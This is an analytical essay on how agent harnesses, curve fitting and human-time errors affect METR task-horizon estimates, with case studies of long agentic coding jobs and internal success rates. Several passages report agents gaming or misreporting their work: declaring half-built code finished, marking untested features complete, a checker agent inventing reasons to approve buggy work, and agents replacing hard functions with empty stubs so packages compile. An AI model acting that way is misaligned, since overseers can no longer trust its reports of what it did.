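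Memory can matter as much as tools in long interactive tasks. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports that one model scored 7.8% on the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 38.3% in another that differed in how it kept and discarded the model's history. The source is a company blog post, which is weak evidence for a fivefold gain, but memory is a plausible explanation because a model that loses track of what it has tried may repeat the same mistakes.

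It is unclear whether better models depend less on their harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Starace predicted the same for GAIA, but on the harder questions, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses of any model after crashed runs were excluded. The GAIA result is less relevant to coding work because the harnesses had unequal tools.

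The harness seems to matter little when it gives a capable model a working command line, accepts the model's output and leaves it enough budget. Mini-SWE-agent meets these conditions with a single tool. METR's scaffolds probably meet them too, given how METR selects and adjusts them for each model. The much larger gaps, such as the 34 points between SWE-agent and a general-purpose harness, are therefore a poor guide to how much METR's horizons would change if the models ran in Claude Code or Codex.

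### Disclosing the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark score come with a "Harness Card". The card would describe the machine the agent works on and its budgets, the tools, how the harness manages context, the agent loop and its retry rules, what the harness logs, how it checks results, and what the agent may do without human approval. They argue that a comparison between models is valid only if all the models use the same disclosed harness, or if the evaluator tests at least two models in at least two harnesses.

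Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept using one standard harness to compare models, but point out that any standard harness suits some models better than others and hides what a better one could add. Separating the model from the harness is artificial for a customer choosing a product, because customers buy the two together. But a reader who sees two models' scores from two different harnesses needs that separation to tell which model is better. Hardy and colleagues' results support this distinction. Leaderboards ranked fixed combinations of model and harness very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but ranked the underlying models much less reliably (0.148 to 0.841).

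A card takes little effort to write, though companies may not want to reveal how a closed product works. A card also goes out of date quickly. According to a study that Liu and Han cite, popular harnesses get more than two updates a day, so a score from last month may belong to a version that few people still use.

The extra runs are the larger expense. The earlier estimate for METR's suite with a large token budget was nearly $14,000 for each combination of model and harness, so testing two models in two harnesses would cost about $55,000. Liu and Han also want every harness comparison to include a rerun, which would double the cost. Evaluators could save some money by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection of tasks from the nine benchmarks they studied would give similarly reliable rankings for about $19,000, compared with more than $47,000 for running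 the benchmarks in full.

A card would not have exposed ForgeCode's downloads. It would have listed web access and the instructions file, but only the run records showed what the agent put in that file. A card also does not stop a developer from trying ten harnesses and publishing the best score, a weakness that Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Running the chosen harness again and publishing the second score too would remove most of the luck in that choice.

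## The harness effect compared with other errors in a horizon estimate

Even a harness that doubled an agent's horizon would usually go unnoticed in a published figure. The 95% confidence interval of a METR estimate has typically run from about half the estimate to twice it, and it is wider for the strongest agents. The estimate also depends on how METR fits its curves and times people, and some of those choices change it about as much as a good harness might.

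### Too few long tasks

Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a better harness had doubled the estimate to 24 hours, or a much worse one had halved it to six, it would still have been inside that interval.

METR's bootstrap resamples the families of related tasks first, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task. The suite contained 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. A bootstrap sample that happens to leave out most of the tasks Opus 4.6 failed can produce a horizon estimate far longer than the longest task.

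The original suite had the same weakness at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours.

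Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in a horizon estimate much more than adding runs of the same tasks. METR reported that with Time Horizon 1.1, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas the kind of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. An evaluator with money for more runs would therefore learn more about a harness by spending it on new tasks.

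### Choices in fitting the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalised steep slopes. This form of regularization made every success curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve gives a strong agent a longer 50% horizon, because most of the agent's results are on tasks it usually completes and the program has to extend the curve to find where success would fall to 50%.

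If an agent succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours with a slope of 1.0 and 14.6 hours with a slope of 0.85, even though the agent's performance is the same. When METR removed nearly all of the regularization penalty from its fit, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

METR then tested reasonable alternatives to its choices. The table shows how several of them change the estimate for Opus 4.6, which is more sensitive than the estimates for the other models because it was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

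| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Human times capped at eight hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Success assumed on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

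All these changes lower the estimate, and the last cuts it by more than half. The shared slope deserves particular attention because it was the best of METR's curves at predicting results on task families left out of the fit.

The agent gets extra successes in the 15-minute row, yet its 50% horizon is shorter. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours. A harness that only prevented careless failures on short tasks could therefore make an agent more reliable and *shorten* its measured 50% horizon. METR found a large effect of this kind only for Opus 4.6, but it is a good reason to compare harnesses on success rates as well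 as horizons.

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls when the public tasks are left out, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better on those five than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks from the suite, and METR thinks the successes are legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

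### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a researcher estimates the time instead, the factor is about four. Many of the tasks that appear longest probably have times that are too high, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest agents.

To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the resulting adjustment. Its author, writing for METR, puts little weight on the exact result and could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

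*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people had a much larger effect, moving horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because the logistic formula depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon, so if every human time is too long by some factor, the horizon is too long by the same factor. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a pool of contractors who are all slower than a typical expert would make every horizon too long.

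METR leaves out failed human attempts because, according to its January note on the limits of the method, contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting such attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The noise adjustment moves horizons in the opposite direction, so the published horizons may be closer to the truth than either correction alone would suggest.

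### Where a small gain looks large

A harness effect expressed as a multiple of the horizon also depends on the agent's starting horizon. The multiple is largest when that horizon is between two and 30 minutes, the range in which Fithian and Nguyen found that tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for AI.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of two-minute tasks and 40% of 30-minute tasks. A new harness adds 0.405 to the log-odds of success at every task length, which raises these success rates to 60% and 50%. The agent's 50% horizon therefore increases from two minutes to 30 minutes, a factor of 15.

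The same gain would also raise success on four-hour tasks from 50% to 60% for an agent with a four-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope of 0.81, but its horizon would only reach about 6.6 hours. The harness would have to raise success on those tasks from 50% to 90% to multiply the horizon by 15.

The flat stretch mostly affects older models. For six systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the more flexible curve changed the estimates substantially, sometimes moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the flexible and straight-line fits nearly coincide. A large multiple from a scaffold experiment with a GPT-4-era model may thus reflect a small improvement, and applying that multiple to an agent that can already do a day's work would be a mistake.

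Fithian warns that the relationship between task length and difficulty may have other flat or steep stretches beyond the 30 hours that the suite covers. If two-day and five-day tasks were about equally hard for AI, a minor change of harness could appear to double an agent's horizon. Comparing harnesses by the gain in log-odds avoids this distortion, but the unit is less intuitive.

### Why paired runs can reveal more

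Comparing two published horizons is a poor way to measure a harness effect. METR calculates each model's interval independently, so both intervals include errors that the estimates share. When two agents attempted the same tasks, the difference between them can be significant even if their intervals overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* correctly points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one is clearly more capable.

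An agent might solve 50 of 100 tasks near its horizon in its old harness and 60 of the same 100 in a new one. If the two results came from different sets of 100 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, and a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

If the agent attempts the same 100 tasks in both harnesses, most tasks will have the same outcome in both and won't affect the comparison. Suppose it solves 13 tasks only in the new harness and three only in the old one. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those 16 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The same ten-point gain is therefore fairly strong evidence of a difference between the harnesses when both are tested on the same tasks.

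Pairing also removes most of the error that the human times add to the comparison. If METR's times are all 30% too long, both horizons are 30% too long, and their ratio is still correct. A change to the fitting method usually moves both horizons in the same direction.

Some errors remain in a paired comparison. Runs vary by chance, and a fault in how an evaluator connects one product to the tasks affects only that product. METR's paired comparison of Claude Code and Codex did not rule out useful gains.

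### The level and the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount has no effect on how fast horizons grow. Suppose the horizon at time t is h₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. A harness that multiplies every model's horizon by k gives

k · h₀ · 2^(t/T) = h₀ · 2^((t + T log₂ k)/T)

If a harness multiplies every horizon by the same factor k, the doubling time T does not change. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the whole line moves up, and agents reach any given horizon T log₂ k earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, a constant factor of 1.5 brings every date forward by 77 days, and a factor of 2 by 131 days. A constant error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times would move the dates by 157 days.

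The exponential trend in horizons is much better established than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even where the horizons changed by more than a factor of two. A METR employee commented on *How to game the METR plot* that many other success curves also produce an exponential trend. METR adds that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much.

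Errors that grow with task length matter more over a short period. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and recent horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised a related worry that a consistent error in METR's estimated times for long tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

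A harness effect could grow in the same way, because compaction and subagents should help most on long tasks. If production harnesses made no difference to the horizons of models from two years ago but double those of today's models, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to about 111 days in those harnesses. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, changing another part of the setup, the token budget, had this kind of effect, with a larger budget making the trend steeper.

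METR's chart alone would probably not reveal whether the harness effect is growing. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fitted about equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts were very different. To detect growth in the harness effect, evaluators would have to run several generations of models on the same tasks in both evaluation scaffolds and production harnesses.

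## Reports of very long jobs done in production harnesses

Most of the tasks METR used to compare harnesses take a person less than a day. Companies have described agents finishing far larger jobs, including two that engineers thought would take a team a year or more. The agents worked in production harnesses such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, often inside another layer of software that started new sessions, carried notes between them and checked the results. The reports are good evidence that such a layer can keep agents working usefully for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a task horizon, because each describes a single job that succeeded.

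### Notes for the next session

A long job outgrows the model's context, so the agent eventually has to continue in a new session without remembering its earlier work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A later summary with the same title lists the typical failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. In later sessions, agents found a half-built program and declared it finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

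Anthropic's design begins with a session that only prepares the project. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, this session writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, then saves them in git, which keeps every earlier version of the code. Each later session reads the progress file and the git history, builds one feature, tests it in a browser and saves the result. In the feature list, the agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, so it can't finish the job by deleting requirements. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness* points out that the agent can go back to the last working version if a new feature breaks an old one.

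The tests matter at least as much as the notes. Suppose a program has 200 features and an agent builds each one correctly 95% of the time. Without tests, the chance that all 200 work is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. If a perfect test catches every failure and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each feature, the chance rises to about 97%. If the test misses one failure in ten, the finished program will still have about one broken feature on average. A harness with good tests can therefore enable an agent that is fairly reliable on short tasks to finish a long list of them.

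### A separate agent to check the work

In March 2026 Anthropic described a more elaborate harness for building whole applications. The engineer who built it had noticed that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and so divided the job among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A builder works through the specification one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. A checker then operates the running application in a browser, as a user would, and reports bugs to the builder. Before each sprint, the builder and checker agree in writing on the criteria the finished work must meet. One sprint in the first test had 27 criteria.

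In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 received a one-sentence request to build a tool for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in the full harness. The single agent produced an editor that looked right, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. According to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*, the full harness worked for about six hours and produced a game that the engineer could play until a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

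The full harness cost more than 20 times as much, so the fair comparison is with 20 single-agent runs. A user who kept the best of those 20 might well have got a working game too. The two systems also built different products, because the planner had expanded the one-sentence prompt into a list of 16 features. In early runs, the checker found real bugs but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer had to spend several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions before it was useful.

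### Parts that newer models made unnecessary

The engineer later removed parts of this harness. The previous version had cleared the context between sessions and started a fresh agent with a handover note. It did this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction did not prevent this. Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, and the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction.

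With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the checker to the end of the build. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the checker, which found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

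It is hard to tell how much each part of the harness contributed. The engineer first tried to simplify it by cutting many parts at once, but performance fell and it was unclear which cut was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better, but the new model arrived during those tests, and the job also changed from the game maker to the music program. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that assumptions about what a model can't do alone become outdated as models improve. A harness effect measured with Opus 4.5 may therefore be a poor guide to the effect with its successors.

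The engineer found the checker worth its cost only on work slightly beyond what the model could do reliably alone. Tasks at an agent's 50% horizon fall in that range. If the pattern holds generally, a checker could lengthen the horizon while barely helping with everyday tasks the model already handles, and the tasks it helps with would get longer with each new model.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

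*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger job. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be good enough to build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Claude Code by itself would eventually have stopped to wait for a reply, so Carlini put it in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, a script started another one on a clean machine with the same instructions.

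Sixteen agents ran at once, with none in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents chose the same task, git forced the second to pick another. Agents also kept progress files, because every new session had to learn the project from scratch. Some agents had special roles, such as merging duplicate code or updating the documentation.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. They printed only a few lines at a time, to avoid filling the context with useless output. Because the model has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, the tests also had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases. When new features began to break old ones near the end, Carlini added stricter checks on every change.

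In two weeks, sixteen Opus 4.6 agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, averaging about $10 and a million tokens each. Even if all the agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens for a single run, so a typical session here probably used fewer tokens than a long METR run, although the two token counts may differ in how they include repeated text.

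The agents made good progress as long as the job could be split into pieces. At first each agent could fix a different failing test, and later each could work on getting the compiler to build a different small program. Building the kernel was a single task that they couldn't divide this way. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so running sixteen was no more useful than running one.

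Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test built most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. A person devised this way of dividing the job, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare against.

The remaining weaknesses were mostly in work that is harder to divide. The code the compiler generates runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all optimizations turned off in GCC. One component had to fit within 32 kilobytes but came out at more than 60, so the compiler hands that step to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. These were limits of Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

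Carlini's account, unusually, also reports failures. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. The endless loop was not enough without a good enough model. Carlini doesn't say how long the job would take a human. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who likened the result to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build. That suggests a good deal of work but not a specific number of hours.

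### Two rewrites of working programs

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in tokens at list prices. Claude Code's dynamic workflows feature provided the harness, so Sumner did not have to write one.

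Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, about 64 agents worked at once, in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or repaired code, two looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

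None of the translated code worked at first. It produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness sorted and divided among the groups, about 1,000 to each. The next step was Bun's own test suite, which has more than a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

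GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how Copilot's agents rewrote the harness that runs them, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub merged it in 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way.

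Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, explains how Toub divided the work. Every agent session had its own copy of the code and could start child sessions that worked separately. One component took 15 child sessions. The existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout, so a mistake in one component was likely to show up before other components depended on it.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other languages. However, no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub says the rewrite cost around $120,000 in tokens and took about three weeks of his time.

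| Project | Duration | Token cost | What the agents checked their work against | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | about 6 hours | over 20 times a single agent's | a checking agent | none given |
| Music program | about 4 hours | $124 | a checking agent | none given |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | test suites and GCC | none given |
| Bun | 11 days | about $165,000 | Bun's test suite and reviewing agents | 3 engineers for about a year |
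| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 | existing tests and human reviewers | a team for a year or two |

The three largest jobs all had a reliable standard of correctness before the agents started, and Engineer's Codex argues that this is why rewrites suit agents well.

### What a horizon for the Bun port would require

The Bun port comes closest to having the numbers needed to calculate a horizon. Sumner estimated that it would take three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. The longest tasks reported for a measured horizon take a person about a working week, so the port was about 150 times longer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would take about 26 months to grow that much. Fable 5 was very probably not two years ahead of the trend in May, and the port differs from a horizon task in ways that account for much of the gap.

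One weakness is that the human time is an estimate, since nobody has done the port by hand. METR found that even its researchers' estimates for much shorter tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of four. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 1,500 to 24,000 hours. Sumner also had in mind engineers who already knew Bun thoroughly, whereas METR measures how long newcomers take.

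The job can also be divided into smaller tasks. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so 6,000 hours is about four hours per file. By METR's definition, a set of independent four-hour tasks counts as a four-hour task, and the best agents of early 2026 already had longer horizons than that. But not all of the port could be done file by file. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 packages, and untangling the circular dependencies between them required a view of the whole program. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took only about two days and fixing the compiler errors about 12 hours, which leaves most of the 11 days for getting the program to run and pass its tests. Estimating a horizon from the port would require the human time for the longest piece that agents could not divide, which nobody recorded.

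People did part of the work. Two minutes into the first full run, agents began to undo one another's changes, and Sumner had them stop using the git commands responsible. Later, agents made packages compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days. At ten hours a day, that would be 110 hours, or less than 2% of 6,000 hours, but in that time Sumner, who created Bun, chose the method and noticed when it was failing. In a METR run, each of these corrections would count as an intervention, and without them the first attempt would probably have failed.

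A horizon also depends on a pass mark set in advance. If the mark was passing Bun's test suite, the port succeeded on 14 May. But the new code had at least 19 regressions, which the team later found and fixed. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out that Bun still had no official release of the Rust version on 27 July, and that the $165,000 didn't seem to include the test servers. That figure also left out the use of Claude after the merge. However, Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, apparently without users noticing much, so the port was good enough for one demanding application well before any official release.

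One success is weak evidence of a high success rate, because an agent that completes such ports only 5% of the time could also have produced it. Ruling out a rate below 50% at the usual 95% confidence level would take five successes in a row, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Ruling out a rate below 80% would take 14. At $165,000 each, five ports would cost $825,000 and 14 would cost $2.3 million. A comparison with a simpler harness would double the cost.

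The five ports would also have to be chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. If 100 companies tried such a rewrite and one in ten succeeded, the public would probably read ten posts about the successes and hear little about the other 90 attempts. Anthropic and GitHub sell the tools they used, which gives them more reason than most to publish successes. Companies that attempt many large rewrites could reveal their success rate with almost no extra work by also publishing how many they gave up on.

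## Success rates recorded when agents do real work

OpenAI has counted successes and failures on the smaller jobs that its researchers give to coding agents every day. Unlike reports of single projects, these records include ordinary failures. Google has released some similar data. At both companies, agents appear to have 80% horizons of around ten minutes on real work, while benchmark-based estimates for the same models are several hours. The harness probably explains little of this difference, since the agents were very likely already running in production harnesses.

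### How OpenAI judged its researchers' sessions

OpenAI published the first set of results in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It drew a random 2% of conversations from January through July. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An agentic classifier, an AI agent that investigates each session, judged whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person.

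Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups, but the agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex work. Over the last six months of the period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could substantially affect the success rate. If 100 sessions included 30 clear successes, 35 clear failures and 35 uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where nothing tests the result, so the remaining sessions may resemble benchmark tasks more than the full range of research work does. OpenAI also left out of its chart any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which is most likely to exclude the longest tasks.

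In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system's task horizon could still be much shorter than that, because a person may have directed it several times during such a task, and it may often fail at tasks it can sometimes complete.

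### Success without help

OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for March and October. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these results with the logistic curve, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their time ranges.

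| Month | Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizons are rough because they come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. With GPT-5's slope of 0.81 instead of the slope implied by the two October results, the October 80% horizon would be 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is more reliable because it is close to the length of the tasks OpenAI measured.

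The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The researchers also changed what they delegated, so these figures don't measure progress in the agents alone. Success rates would rise without any better model if people learned which tasks agents handle well. If people handed over harder work as models improved, the records would understate the improvement.

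Success rates varied widely with the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from 1 August to 18 October agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the difference in log-odds would correspond to a twentyfold difference in horizon. They may well differ in length, but a change in the mix of work could clearly change a company's average substantially.

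Agents did not complete 75% of the complex inference coding tasks alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes these tasks as failures, but they presumably include some that agents completed after a correction.

Counting successes that involved human help makes the measured horizon much longer. If half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October involved an intervention, agents completed 35% of tasks of that length alone and another 35% with help. With GPT-5's slope, the combined 70% implies a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours for a person and an agent working together, about seven times the horizon for the agent alone. The share of successes with help in October may be lower than half, because agents improved during the year.

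### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the internal records with forecasts based on benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks and forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task an agent can do in practice. The comparison uses OpenAI's November data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. All the ratios below are for 80% success.

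| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, matched to the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress | 111 | 114 |
| Capability index, best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Naam gives the last benchmark horizon as 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from two groups of tasks. If the first row uses the same internal figures, its benchmark horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's.

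The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares the same models. The multiples of 133 and 177 also include any lead the best model had over the models in use at the two companies.

These benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not measured directly by METR. Epoch AI's index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Such an extrapolation fits a line relating ECI scores to the logarithm of the METR horizon, using models that have both, and then uses the line to convert a newer model's ECI score into a horizon. Because the line gives the logarithm of the horizon, a modest error in the index can make the estimated horizon several times too long or too short.

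*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, also points to limited autonomy in its overall assessment. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components of this work are becoming automated, according to the report, but humans remain involved.

### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some real tasks are impossible.

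ECI could well be wrong by a factor of two or three for a particular model. To explain a factor of 33, it would have to be wrong by about five doublings of the horizon, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's more recent results also give a similar benchmark horizon without using ECI. The reported 50% horizon for the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, is about 40 hours, a working week. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is between 6.7 and 10 hours, compared with the estimate of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models based on ECI.

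The comparison at 50% success is less extreme. A benchmark horizon of 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October records. The 40-hour figure is uncertain, and some sessions may have used older models. But this comparison doesn't depend on the least reliable part of the curve, as the 80% comparison does.

The second objection hardly affects the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves, but a lead for Anthropic could mean that the gap isn't common to the whole industry. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The result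 measures how much supervised work Claude does and can't be converted into a success rate at a given task length.

Outside evidence on Anthropic is also hard to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Agents could speed up research this much while still needing frequent corrections, so the finding doesn't conflict with short horizons at OpenAI.

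The third objection is more serious, because even a fairly small share of impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon enormously.

### Failures that have nothing to do with length

Some research requests can't be fulfilled, for example because the data no longer exists or because a fault lies in hardware that the agent can't reach. METR's suite contains few such tasks, because most of its tasks have been completed by at least one person.

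Suppose a share q of the real tasks is impossible at every length. The success rate becomes

p = (1 − q) / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

h is the 50% horizon the agent would have on the tasks that are possible. If q is 10%, the agent must succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. If q is 20%, no task is short enough for the agent to reach 80% overall. The table uses GPT-5's slope.

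| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon shortened by a factor of | 50% horizon shortened by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 19% | 40 | 1.8 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 1.9 |

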